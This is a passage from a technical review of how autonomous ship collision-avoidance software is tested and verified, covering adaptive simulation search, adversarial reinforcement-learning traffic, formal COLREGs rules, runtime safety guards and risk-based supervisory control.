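Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. If five numbers describe an encounter, such as the other ship's speed, course, bearing, distance and length, and each can take 20 values, there are 3.2 million combinations. At two minutes each, running them all on one computer would take about 12 years. Adding another ship multiplies the number of combinations again.

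Torben and colleagues reduce the work by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of a scenario nobody has run and how uncertain that estimate is. The model assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, so its estimates are precise near scenarios already simulated and uncertain far from them.

Suppose the tester has run a few encounters and varies only the speed of the other ship. For three untested speeds, the model might give these figures, where the last column is the estimate minus twice its standard deviation:

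| Other ship's speed | Estimated score | Standard deviation | Plausible low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 knots | +220 | 20 | +180 |
| 14 knots | +90 | 30 | +30 |
| 20 knots | +160 | 100 | −40 |

The tester should run 20 knots next because its score is the only one that could plausibly be negative, even though the estimate for 14 knots is lower. After that run, the computer updates the model with the new score and chooses the next speed. The tester can stop after finding a failure, or when the lowest plausible score is above zero for every speed in the range.

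In a case study, Torben and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel. They report that their testing method finished in a feasible time and found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or brute force.

The weak point is the assumption that similar scenarios have similar scores. Collision-avoidance software often contains thresholds. The software by Patil and colleagues, for example, treats a meeting as head-on if the angle is within 5 degrees, although other researchers have used 15. The software may therefore respond quite differently to a ship at 4.9 degrees and one at 5.1 degrees, and the score can jump between them. If a failure occurs only in a narrow band beside the threshold, a smooth model may predict with high confidence that there is no failure there. Testers who know the thresholds can run extra tests on both sides of each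 one, but they can't do this if the manufacturer keeps the code secret.

### Steering other ships towards a collision

A few starting values cannot describe an encounter in which other vessels keep changing course. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to steer the other ships so that they collide with the ship under test. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward.

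The simulator uses co-simulation, in which separate models of the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot, wind and current run side by side and exchange data at set intervals. All the models follow the Functional Mock-up Interface standard, so a manufacturer can supply its collision-avoidance software as a file that the tester connects to the simulator without seeing the code. The tester can later swap the file for a competitor's.

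The collision-avoidance software in this study was deliberately limited. For each other ship, it calculates when the two will be closest and how far apart they will then be, assuming that neither changes course or speed. With r for the relative position and ν for the relative velocity, the formulas are:

time to closest approach = −(r · ν) / (ν · ν)

distance at closest approach = |r + ν × time|

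At the start of the night crossing, these values are 21 minutes and zero metres. If several ships pose a danger, the software reacts only to the one with the highest risk score, by going to half throttle and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. It can therefore turn away from one ship and into the path of another. Sitorus and colleagues already knew about this weakness, so the experiment mainly tests whether the search can find it.

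A DNV program generated 100 starting situations, each with two other ships. The search program could give each of these ships up to five new waypoints, with a turn of no more than 30 degrees at a time. Its training favoured collisions and interception courses, and penalised wide misses and abrupt changes of direction. After 10 million training steps, which took about five days on 64 processor cores, it produced these results:

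| Software under test | Search program | Collisions in 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | Trained against this version | 68 |
| Turns to port | Same program without further training | 19 |
| Either version | Trained further against both | 55 |

The search found the known weakness many times. An earlier version of the method, which controlled only one other ship, had found near-collisions but no collisions.

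These numbers measure how often the search succeeds, not how often the ship would fail at sea. The figure fell from 68 to 19 when the ship turned to port because the search program had trained only against a ship that turned to starboard. The drop therefore doesn't show that turning to port is safer, and the COLREGs require a turn to starboard when two power-driven vessels meet head-on.

The lack of a collision in the other 32 situations does not show that the software coped with them either. In some, the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach its vessel. In one, a different training algorithm caused a collision when the main one did not. Sitorus and colleagues also scored the program on the same 100 situations they had used to train it, and they didn't compare it with a search that picks waypoints at random, so it is unclear how well the program would do in new situations or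 how much the training contributed.

The failures this method finds may also be implausible. Its standard form, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure, calculating likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of the individual events. Sitorus and colleagues favour small changes of direction, using a bell curve centred on no change. This produces smooth tracks, but a ship on a smooth track can still turn into the side of another ship, which hardly any officer would do.

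Some of these collisions may have been impossible for any software to avoid. A tester could separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions by replaying each track against a much better controller, perhaps one that is given the other ships' future paths. If that controller avoids the collision, the software under test should probably have avoided it too, or at least come closer to doing so.

### Traffic that follows the rules

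Ordinary traffic is hard to simulate because ships react to each other. In many tests, the other ships hold a straight course or repeat a recorded track, whatever the ship under test does. If the ship under test replaces a vessel from the recording, another ship may turn to avoid the original vessel's position and sail straight at the ship under test.

The Intelligent Sailing Model by Krasowski and colleagues simulates ships that react to others according to the COLREGs. In a crossing, a simulated ship goes through these steps:

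1. It checks whether a collision is possible within a set time if both ships continue as they are.
2. From the position and heading of the other ship, it works out whether it has to give way. If it is the stand-on vessel, it holds its course and speed.
3. If it has to give way, and the danger lasts longer than a set reaction time, it turns to starboard by at least 45 degrees to pass behind the other ship.
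4. When the other ship is far enough behind, it steers parallel to its old course, and then heads for its original destination.

A separate program looks 90 seconds ahead and chooses the turning rate and acceleration that keep the ship close to this path. Because the rules and the steering are separate, a tester can replace a container ship with a tanker without rewriting the rules.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the model with a container ship and then with a tanker. In 2,000 dangerous situations where both vessels used the model, no ships collided and about 98 percent reached their destination. In another 2,000 where the other vessel did not react, the container ship collided in 2.8 percent and the tanker in 4.1 percent. There were no collisions in 49 situations taken from recorded traffic.

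All the collisions happened when the simulated ship was the stand-on vessel and the other ship failed to give way. The model leaves out the last-minute manoeuvre that the COLREGs require of a stand-on vessel, so the simulated ship holds its course until the two collide. If the ship under test failed to give way to such a vessel, the simulation would overstate the number of collisions, since a real officer would often turn away in time. But if every other ship gives way perfectly, the simulation will understate the number, because it never tests how the software handles a ship that breaks the rules.

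Testers need a mixture of ships, including some that obey the rules, some that do nothing and some that turn the wrong way. The model provides only ships that obey the rules, and these are all power-driven vessels on the open sea. It has no fishing boats with nets out. It also has no shallow water, so it could not reproduce the sandbank in the night crossing.

### A contract for each part of a ferry

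When a simulated ferry passes too close to a kayak, the fault may lie in the lookout software, the planning software or the thrusters. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification Principles* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to separate these faults. Each part gets a "contract" that specifies what it guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. The contracts and the evidence for them go into an assurance case, the structured argument that the ferry is safe enough for its use.

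The ferry in their example crosses on a fixed path and avoids obstacles by changing speed:

| Part | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Person or system responsible for the ferry | Not yet specified | A valid route and a safe minimum distance in the settings |
| Lookout software | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location | Positions and movements of obstacles and of the ferry, within an agreed accuracy |
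| Planning software | Valid settings, accurate data from the lookout, and accurate manoeuvring | A next position and speed that keep the ferry safe, allowing for those inaccuracies |
| Positioning system | A target position and speed to aim for | The ferry reaches the target within an agreed accuracy |
| Whole ferry | Still to be worked out | A safe minimum distance from obstacles |

Each assumption in the planning software has a matching guarantee from another part of the system. Suppose the minimum distance is 50 metres, the lookout can be wrong by up to 10 metres, and the positioning system by up to 5. The planning software then has to aim for 65 metres. If the lookout misplaces a kayak by 25 metres and the positioning system is off by 5, the ferry may come as close as 35 metres to it. The planning software has met its contract but the lookout has not, so engineers know to fix the lookout.

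Glomsrud and colleagues discuss simulation mainly for testing the planning software. The assumptions determine what the tests should cover, which in this case is every combination of errors up to 10 metres in the lookout and 5 metres in positioning. The guarantee sets the pass criterion, such as a distance score of zero or more. The assumptions also apply to the simulator, whose model of the lookout must produce data of the agreed accuracy.

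The same approach could work for the other contracts. A tester could run the positioning system against simulated wind and current to see whether it stays within 5 metres, or feed the lookout simulated images of kayaks at known positions. A program could check the settings to confirm that the route stays in deep water. A simulation of the whole ferry, with all the real software connected, would show whether the parts work together as predicted from the contracts.

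Contracts should also reduce the testing needed after an update. If a manufacturer replaces the lookout software and shows that the new version meets the same guarantee, the evidence for the planning software still holds. Without contracts, the developer might have to repeat every test after any change.

The lookout's assumption that obstacles behave as expected at that location has no matching guarantee, because nobody can promise how kayakers will behave. A simulation can show what would happen if a kayaker suddenly turned back, but finding out how often kayakers do this requires observation at the crossing. A contract also doesn't specify what a part does when its assumptions fail, so the ferry needs a way to detect such failures and enter a fallback state.

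The example is still more a plan for an assurance case than a finished one. The contracts contain no figures for the agreed accuracy, and Glomsrud and colleagues report no simulation results. They write that research is ongoing into how to derive the tests, pass criteria and simulator requirements from a contract.

### From test results to a failure rate

A developer may be able to report that the software passed 99 percent of its simulated encounters. To turn this into a failure rate at sea, the developer also needs to know how often each kind of encounter occurs there:

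failure rate = sum over all kinds of encounter of (share of encounters × chance of failure in that kind)

With invented figures, the same software can have very different failure rates:

| Kind of encounter | Software fails in | Share on an ocean route | Share on a coastal route | Share in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ship crossing in open water | 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 80% | One third |
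| One ship crossing near a shoal | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 15% | One third |
| Two ships crossing at once | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 5% | One third |
| Overall failure rate | | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 143 |

The test set has the highest failure rate because it contains so many difficult encounters. These encounters help find faults, and they don't bias the estimate if the developer knows how common each type of encounter is in real traffic and reweights the results to match. Without those shares, the developer can't convert the test result into a probability of failure, however many scenarios the simulator has run. Adaptive searches make the conversion harder because they return to scenarios that look dangerous and may produce hundreds of nearly identical failures.

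Ships' radio identification signals can be used to estimate how often some types of encounter occur. The 49 recorded situations that Krasowski and colleagues used came from about 30 gigabytes of data on US coastal traffic in January 2019. They kept only cases where the ships' paths crossed and the ships came close together, so they probably excluded encounters that a crew resolved early. Small boats often carry no transmitter, so many are missing from the data. If an approval covers only one short route, encounters are easier to count because someone can put a radar and a camera on the shore.

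The simulator also has to be accurate enough, and more runs do not correct an error that every run shares. Suppose the simulated ship starts turning ten seconds sooner than the real one. At a closing speed of 17 knots, the ships come 87 metres closer in that time, so a run that scored +10 might have been a failure at sea. Developers can check the simulator by giving it and the real ship the same commands and measuring how far their tracks differ. They will mostly do this for ordinary turns in good weather, though, and the tracks may differ more in emergencies, where developers need the simulator most.

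Events missing from the simulator are harder to deal with. If one encounter in 1,000 involves such an event, and the software mishandles half of these, it fails in at least 1 in 2,000 encounters, even after a million simulated runs without a failure. For example, a tug may be towing a barge on a 500-metre line. Software that has not recognised the tow treats the gap between them as open water and may steer the ship through the middle of it. A simulator that includes the tug and the barge but not the line would record a smallest distance of 250 metres and a score of +50.

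## Formal proofs and runtime guards for learned controllers

Simulation shows what the software does only in the encounters that somebody runs. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter of a given kind that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody thought to simulate. But a proof that left out the towing line between a tug and its barge would be as misleading as a simulator that left it out.

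Proofs are especially attractive for learned controllers because an engineer cannot find a neural network's mistakes by reading it. One option is to prove properties of a separate, simpler program that limits what the network can do, without verifying the network itself.

### How a controller learns to avoid collisions

Sitorus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer ships into collisions. The same method can train a ship to avoid them, by repeating four steps:

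1. The controller receives a list of numbers that describe the situation.
2. Its neural network turns the numbers into a command, such as a thrust and a turning force.
3. The simulator moves all the ships forward and calculates a reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that commands which led to more reward than expected become more likely.

Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated 1:70 scale model of a supply ship for about 4,000 episodes. The ship earned reward for progress along its route and lost reward for coming close to obstacles, with a larger loss for hitting one.

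This reward reflects the COLREGs through a penalty proportional to a collision risk index between 0 and 1, rather than as rules. The index gives weights of 0.3 each to the predicted closest approach and the present distance, and 0.2 each to the other ship's bearing and how directly that ship is approaching. It treats ships to starboard as riskier than ships to port, so the controller can reduce its penalty by passing port to port, as the COLREGs require in a head-on meeting. Larsen and colleagues added the term for how directly the other ship is approaching after they found that the rest of the index did not deter their ship from crossing ahead of others.

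A reward of this kind discourages rule-breaking but does not prevent it, so the controller may learn to break a rule if doing so saves enough time.

Larsen and colleagues tested the trained controller in head-on meetings, crossings from starboard and crossings from port, varying the other ship's angles by up to 5 degrees. The controller behaved correctly in all 100 episodes of each type. The true failure rate for each type could still be as high as nearly 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and that limit applies only to encounters like those tested.

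Larsen and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee that this behavior translates into more complex scenarios". They also tested the controller among recorded traffic in the Trondheim Fjord, but they show example tracks and give no failure rate. The simulated sea had no wind, waves or current, and the controller read the other ships' velocities directly from the simulator. Larsen and colleagues concentrated on Rules 14 to 16 because they found the rules on safe speed and on clear, early action particularly hard to quantify.

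### Writing the collision rules in logic

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, turned the rules into prohibitions written in temporal logic, the family of languages that includes STL. They used three main operators, G ("always"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"). Limits in square brackets restrict an operator to a period of time.

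With the values they chose, the rule for a give-way vessel in a crossing looks roughly like this:

G( crossing persists → F[0, 130 s] (clear turn to starboard) and F[60 s, 200 s] (no collision possible) )

If a crossing situation lasts longer than a reaction time of 60 seconds, the ship must make a clear turn of at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, a collision must no longer be possible. A stand-on vessel must not turn until it is no longer the stand-on vessel. An emergency rule, which covers the last-minute manoeuvre when the other ship fails to act, overrides all the others.

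The formula is precise because Krasowski and Althoff supplied numbers that the COLREGs leave out. For example, they count a collision as possible only if it would happen within 420 seconds. In the night crossing, the crossing rule would therefore start to apply seven minutes before the predicted collision, with the ships about two nautical miles apart, which an officer might well consider late. A ship could satisfy the formula in every encounter and still act later than Rule 16 intends.

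### Restricting the controller to verified actions

Krasowski and Althoff gave their controller a list of 49 actions, nearly all of them combinations of a turning rate and an acceleration. At each step, a separate program works out which actions comply with the rules, and the controller can choose only from those. The program works like this:

- If no rule applies, it allows every ordinary action.
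- If the ship is the stand-on vessel, it allows only one action, which is to hold course and speed.
- If the ship has to give way, the program tries each sufficiently large turn in the right direction. It predicts both ships' tracks for up to 200 seconds, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed. It keeps a manoeuvre only if the ships stay apart throughout, with a safety margin around the other ship, and no collision is possible at the end.
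- If the other ship could reach the ship's own path within three minutes, a separate emergency controller takes over. To check for this, the program calculates every position the other ship could reach. With the maximum acceleration that Krasowski and Althoff assume, that ship could be up to about 730 metres from its expected position after three minutes.

They trained ten controllers of each type and tested them on 600 artificial encounters. One type received only a general penalty for collisions. Another also received a reward for following the COLREGs, an approach similar to that of Larsen and colleagues.

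| Controller | Collisions | Rule violations per run | Reached goal | Average run | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 3.13% | 2.65 | 86.8% | 566 s | None available |
| Additional COLREGs reward | 2.85% | 2.24 | 90.7% | 544 s | None available |
| Trained and tested with verified actions | 0% | 0 | 86.3% | 647 s | 6.2% |
| Collision penalty only, verified actions added after training | 0% | 0 | 44.0% | 678 s | 10.1% |
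| COLREGs reward, verified actions added after training | 0% | 0 | 47.6% | 702 s | 10.0% |

The additional reward hardly reduced collisions, while the restriction eliminated them. Performance fell moderately when the controller trained with the restriction from the start. It reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the best unrestricted controller, and its runs took 19 percent longer. The goal was a strip only 60 metres wide, so a vessel that missed it may have taken a detour without being in danger.

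Adding the restriction after training cut the success rate almost in half. Krasowski and Althoff think this is because the restriction led the ship into situations it had rarely met in training. The effect was much smaller in 49 encounters from recorded traffic, where the success rate of the controller with the COLREGs reward fell from 84.7 to 82.4 percent. Those encounters were also easier. Without the restriction, each type of controller collided in two of 490 runs, or 0.41 percent.

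Krasowski and Althoff's proof covers compliance with the written formulas, while the absence of collisions is an experimental result. They could not verify the emergency manoeuvre because the COLREGs do not define what it means to minimise risk at the last minute. They also left to future work a proof that a permitted action always exists when the ship has to give way. Instead, they tuned the time limits by hand so that the ship would detect an encounter early enough.

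A guarantee of this kind also requires more computing and modelling of the surroundings. For that reason, Krasowski and colleagues accepted a method without guarantees when they later used the same formal rules to simulate ordinary traffic.

### Correcting a command

A runtime guard can also let the controller propose any command and change it only when necessary. Many guards use a control barrier function, a number that measures how much safety margin the vessel has left. At each step, the guard solves this problem:

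choose u from U to minimise (u − u_des)², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the vessel's state, here its position and heading.
- u_des is the command that the controller proposes, and u is the command that the guard sends on.
- U is the set of commands the vessel can physically carry out.
- h(x) is the safety margin. It is zero at the last moment when the vessel can still avoid the obstacle, and negative after that.
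- ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u.
- α sets how fast the margin may shrink. It increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so a vessel with a large margin may use it up quickly, while one with no margin left may not lose any more.

Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, built such a guard for a small boat that rides on underwater wings. The boat travels at 5 metres per second and turns at up to 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 10 metres. The guard treats the edge of each obstacle as a straight line. For a stationary obstacle, the margin is

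h = distance to the line − radius of the boat − r(1 − cos β)

Here r is the radius of the tightest turn, and β is the angle the boat must turn to run parallel to the line. The last term is the room the boat needs for that turn.

If the boat, which has a radius of 1 metre, is heading straight for the line, β is 90 degrees and the turn needs 10 metres. At a distance of 14 metres, the margin is 14 − 1 − 10 = 3 metres. Going straight on would use up 5 metres of margin per second. Turning at a rate of ω radians per second reduces the room still needed by 10ω metres per second, so the margin changes at a rate of −5 + 10ω. In the sea trials, Trende and Ögren set α(h) equal to h, which means that a margin of 3 metres may shrink by at most 3 metres per second:

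−5 + 10ω ≥ −3, so ω ≥ 0.2

If the controller proposes a gentle left turn of 0.05 radians per second, the guard replaces it with a left turn of 0.2. The same calculation at other distances gives these results:

| Distance to the line | Margin h | Left turn the guard requires | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 9 m | None | 0.05, as proposed |
| 14 m | 3 m | At least 0.2 rad/s | 0.2 |
| 11 m | 0 m | At least 0.5 rad/s | 0.5, the tightest turn |
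| 10 m | −1 m | At least 0.6 rad/s | No permitted command exists |

In the last row, the guard's problem has no solution because even the tightest turn would carry the boat's side 1 metre over the line. Trende and Ögren prove that, for a single straight line moving at constant velocity, the boat can stay clear for ever if the margin is at least zero for a left or a right turn, and that otherwise no controller can keep it clear. The guard therefore has to act before the margin reaches zero.

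A boat can run out of safe turns more easily when there are several obstacles. In the corner of a harbour, a left turn may clear one wall and a right turn the other, while neither clears both. The guard therefore requires that turning in a single direction clear every obstacle. This keeps the boat out of channels too narrow for a U-turn, which makes sense for a vessel whose guard assumes a fixed speed. The rule would suit the container ship in the night crossing less well, because slowing down is one of that ship's main options.

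A straight line also exaggerates the size of a round obstacle, so the guard may find no solution when one exists. Trende and Ögren reduced this problem by having the guard try 12 lines at different angles and pick the one that interferes least with the proposed command. In 500 simulations with a moving obstacle, the average delay was 6.8 seconds, compared with 10.3 seconds for a guard that always placed the line square to the obstacle. The average closest distance fell from about 2 metres to 10 centimetres.

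Ten centimetres is acceptable only in a mathematical sense. Trende and Ögren point out that a designer can add a known margin for errors, which is easier when the guard's own caution is predictable. Their guard does not yet take account of the COLREGs, whose rules about who gives way depend on more than distance, so it could let a boat cut across a ferry's bow as long as the two didn't collide. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) uses the same type of inequality to limit commands such as thruster speeds, and gives avoiding imminent collisions as an example of a suitable requirement.

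### Looking ahead before sending a command

A guard can also predict the vessel's track. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023) added a predictive safety filter to a learned controller for the same type of model ship that Larsen and colleagues used. At each step, the filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the track safe for the next 25 seconds. By the usual scaling for ships, this equals about three and a half minutes for the full-sized ship.

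A track is safe if the ship stays at least 5 metres from every obstacle and ends in a state from which it can remain safe indefinitely. Without the condition on the final state, the filter might approve a track that is clear for 25 seconds but leaves the ship unable to avoid a collision one second later. The filter penalizes changes in thrust far more than changes in steering, so it will usually turn the ship rather than slow it down.

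Vaaler and colleagues handled cases where no safe action exists by relaxing the safety conditions. The filter can break them, at a high penalty, so it always finds a command and the software keeps running. But a ship can then receive a command that the filter predicts will bring it too close to an obstacle.

Vaaler and colleagues tested the filter in randomised simulations of varying difficulty and report that it kept the vessel safe. But the filter received the exact position, shape and velocity of other ships, and it predicted that they would hold their course and speed. The guarantee about the final state applied only to a simplified model of the ship, and Vaaler and colleagues recommend checking it against the full model.

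When no safe action exists, the planner by Patil and colleagues stops the vessel, while Krasowski and Althoff's system switches to an emergency controller. An administration should ask to see tests of the ship's response, because the ship uses it only after the proof has stopped applying.

### What a proof leaves open

The night crossing shows how quickly a ship can leave the area that a proof covers. Krasowski and Althoff make five assumptions:

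| Assumption | In the night crossing |
|---|---|
| Open sea, with no traffic lanes or fixed obstacles | There is a sandbank to starboard |
| Only one other vessel, and both are power-driven | True, until a third vessel appears |
| The ship moves as the model predicts | Only approximately, since the model has no wind, current or sideways drift |
| The software knows the other vessel's position, heading and speed exactly | One radar has failed |
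| No collision rule applies at the start | True, if the software is already running |

The assumption about how the ship moves is probably the easiest to check, because engineers can compare the model's predictions with the ship's actual movement. In sea trials, the hydrofoil boat kept further from obstacles than it had in simulation. Trende and Ögren think the boat did not respond to turning commands quite as their model predicted. The error increased the boat's distance from obstacles, but on another vessel it could use up the safety margin.

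These methods also assume that other vessels stay within certain limits. Trende and Ögren assume that an obstacle's edge does not approach faster than the boat can travel, because the boat could not otherwise outrun it. Krasowski and Althoff assume a maximum speed of 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots, when they calculate where another ship could go. A fast ferry could exceed that speed and end up outside the area the program had calculated. Raising the limit would cover the ferry but make the program declare emergencies more often in ordinary traffic.

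With a third vessel, the container ship might have to hold its course and speed for a vessel to port while giving way to one to starboard. The COLREGs give no method for resolving this conflict, so Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can develop a formal verification for such cases until the rules are clearer. Officers resolve them with judgement, and the COLREGs rely on this. Rule 8 calls for "good seamanship", and Rule 2 allows departures from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

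Parts of good seamanship can be formalised. For example, a panel of masters could agree on how early to turn in open water, and a program could enforce their figure. But a formal proof would show only that the ship follows that figure. An exception for special circumstances is even harder to formalise, because someone would have to list the circumstances in advance.

### When the software misjudges what is there

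The assumption of perfect sensing matters most, since the proof is about the ships in the computer's picture rather than the ships at sea.

Designers can allow for measurement errors if they know how large the errors can be. Patil and colleagues enlarge the area a vessel might occupy to cover the largest possible error in its position, and rule out more courses and speeds to cover errors in its velocity. If the position may be wrong by 100 metres and the velocity by 0.5 metres per second, the vessel could be 400 metres from its predicted position after ten minutes. The guard remains valid with these allowances, but the ship has to stay further from the vessel.

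A margin around each detected vessel doesn't protect a vessel that the software has failed to detect. Learned perception, such as a neural network that picks out boats in camera images, can overlook or mislabel an object that differs from its training images.

Repeated observations help less when a network's misses share a cause. If a network misses a boat in 5 percent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten images in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. But if the network misses the boat because the boat has an unusual shape or sits low against a dark shore, it may miss the boat in all ten. The average detection rate can be the same in both cases, so testers need to know how long the network goes without detecting each vessel, and for which types of vessel and conditions this happens.

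Condensing the sensor data can also remove important information. Larsen and colleagues divided their ship's surroundings into sectors and gave the controller a few numbers for each. They acknowledge that the controller could not determine how large another ship was or whether a sector contained more than one obstacle. A second boat behind the nearest one would not affect the controller's decision until the first had moved away.

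A guard offers little protection against such errors if it relies on the same perception output as the controller. When the camera network misses a kayak, the controller proposes a course through it and the guard approves the course. Giving the guard its own sensor and a simpler task works better. A guard that treats every solid radar echo as an obstacle does not need to identify the object, though it will also react to some waves and seabirds, and it may miss a kayak that reflects radar poorly.

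A guard that enforces the COLREGs needs the correct type for the other vessel, and a wrong label can make the guard harmful. Suppose a container ship meets a vessel that is crossing from port with its nets out but has not set the signal to show that it is fishing. The rules that Krasowski and Althoff formalised treat every vessel as power-driven, so the container ship would count as the stand-on vessel. From seven minutes before the collision, the guard would allow the ship only to hold its course and speed, which would block the correct action of keeping clear. If the fishing vessel were moving at 3 knots, the emergency controller would take over about five minutes before the collision. Without the guard, the learned controller might have turned earlier.

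### Adapting, retraining and learning at sea

Software can adjust to its surroundings without learning anything new. In the study by Vaaler and colleagues, a program on the model ship estimates the force of wind and current from the difference between the ship's predicted and actual motion, and the filter can use this estimate to improve its predictions. The estimate changes constantly, but the formula that produces it is fixed, so a tester can try the program in currents of every strength up to the design limit. The simulations limited the disturbances in this way, with currents of up to about 20 percent of the ship's maximum speed.

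Retraining changes the controller's formula, and may do so even with the same data and reward, because training involves random choices. Krasowski and Althoff therefore trained ten controllers of each type and reported averages. A ship would carry only one controller, so its owner needs the results for that one.

A guard reduces the work that follows retraining. Krasowski and Althoff's proof applies to any controller that has to choose from the verified actions, whatever the controller has learned. If the guard, its ship model and its sensors are unchanged, the proof still holds for the new version. Several other things need checking again:

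- How often does the guard intervene, and how often does the ship need emergency control? The success rate that fell from 90.7 to 47.6 percent shows how badly an unchanged guard can work with a controller that trained without it.
- What does the new version do within the permitted actions? It may turn later or pass closer than the old one without breaking any formal rule. Running both versions through the same encounters would reveal the differences.
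- Does it still handle the encounters that the old version handled? A network can get worse at one task while it improves at another. Some of the test encounters should be ones that the developer has never used for training.
- If the developer has retrained the perception software, are its errors still within the limits that the guard assumes? If they are not, the proof no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the guard.

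The MASS Code requires testing throughout the software's life, but it does not specify which tests a retrained controller must repeat. The submitter and the administration could agree on these tests in the original test plan, before anyone has an interest in getting a particular update approved.

Learning that continues in service is harder to approve because there is no finished version to test. A guard makes it less risky. In Krasowski and Althoff's experiments, controllers limited to verified actions had no collisions or rule violations even during training, while unrestricted controllers collided in about 5 percent of training episodes. But those results come from a simulator in which all the assumptions held. At sea, a controller that keeps learning could get worse at crowded crossings after several weeks in empty water, or learn to rely on the guard to correct its mistakes.

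The owner could retest the software after every change. If it changed each night, 100 computers could run 30,000 simulated encounters before the next day. But if 20 ships each learned from their own voyages, they would soon have 20 different controllers, and testing them all overnight would take 2,000 computers. It is simpler for the ships to record data and for the owner to retrain one controller ashore, test it and send the same fixed version to the whole fleet. The ships would improve more slowly, but an investigator would know which software was making the decisions at the time of an accident.

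## Studies of software that changes the rules of operation

A ship whose controller has not been retrained since its last approval can still behave differently in fog and in clear weather if a policy layer changes the controller's settings. This software sits above the controllers and selects modes, limits or controllers according to the conditions and the estimated risk.

### Why fixed settings fail

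Suppose the container ship in the night crossing runs into fog with half a mile of visibility, and its radar has missed a small boat stopped ahead. At 12 knots, the ship reaches the boat two and a half minutes after the cameras could first detect it. At 6 knots, it takes five minutes. But a permanent 6-knot limit would make every voyage take twice as long, even in clear weather.

A fixed safety distance causes similar problems. Blindheim, Johansen and Utne (2023), in *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, simulated a ship passing between islands near Giske in Norway. A 50-metre buffer around the shallows left the ship room to choose its track, a 200-metre buffer restricted it much more, and a 400-metre buffer would have closed the strait and forced the ship to go round both islands. The safe passing distance also depends on equipment, because a distance that is adequate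 with two radars may be too small with one.

A policy layer can change several things, and each change has a drawback:

| What changes | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow from 12 to 6 knots in fog | Later arrival and a less effective rudder |
| Safety distance | Pass other ships at 1,000 metres instead of 500 after a radar fails | May leave no room in a narrow channel |
| Machinery mode | Start a second generator before entering a strait | More fuel and wear |
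| Route | Go outside an island instead of through the strait | Longer voyage, and under the MASS Code the master has to approve the new plan |
| Controller | Switch to a simpler controller when camera images are poor | The new controller takes over in the middle of a manoeuvre |

### Three layers of collision avoidance

One way to keep such changes under control is to give each layer of software a limited job. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, did this for the *Telemetron*, a fast boat with an outboard engine. (The lead author is not the Eriksen who studied near misses in engine rooms.)

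| Layer | What it takes into account | What it may change | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Land, shallows and currents | The planned track and speed, chosen to save energy | Other vessels |
| Middle | Other vessels and the COLREGs | The track for the next part of the voyage | Last-minute emergencies |
| Bottom | Vessels that are close or ignore the rules | The immediate course and speed | The voyage plan |

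The top layer normally runs before departure. The middle layer runs repeatedly and follows the planned track except when avoiding other vessels. It penalizes changes of course and speed in a way that favours one clear turn over a series of small ones, as Rule 8 requires. If the boat is the stand-on vessel in a crossing, the middle layer holds course and speed, but the bottom layer may still turn the boat if the other vessel comes too close.

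The middle layer uses an optimisation method that is efficient but sometimes fails to find an answer. The bottom layer tries a limited list of manoeuvres and picks the best. This method is cruder but much less likely to fail, so the bottom layer serves as a backup for the middle one.

The software decides which collision rule applies by putting each nearby vessel in one of six states: safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. It looks at the angle between the vessels, how close they will come if neither turns, and how soon. The thresholds for leaving a state differ from those for entering it. For example, a vessel might enter the give-way state when its predicted passing distance falls below 1,000 metres and leave it only when that distance rises above 1,200 metres. If both limits were 1,000 metres, a prediction that wavered between 980 and 1,020 metres would switch the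 rule on and off every few seconds.

Every change of state has to pass through "safe". If a vessel in the give-way state suddenly turns towards the boat, its state therefore cannot change directly to "emergency", and Eriksen and colleagues say this question deserves more attention. The bottom layer limits the effect of this restriction because it acts without waiting for the state to change.

Eriksen and colleagues tested the design in three simulated scenarios, some with several vessels and several rules in force at once, and some with vessels that ignored the rules. The boat avoided collision in all three. This shows that the layers can work together, but three scenarios are too few to set a useful upper limit on the failure rate.

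The engineers set the thresholds in advance, so the software chooses which rule applies but not how cautious to be. Adjusting the level of caution requires an estimate of risk.

### Updating the risk during the voyage

A group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology has spent several years building such estimates into ship control. According to Thomas Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), this work is needed because existing control systems are very good at saving fuel and money but often cannot assess safety, which crews do routinely.

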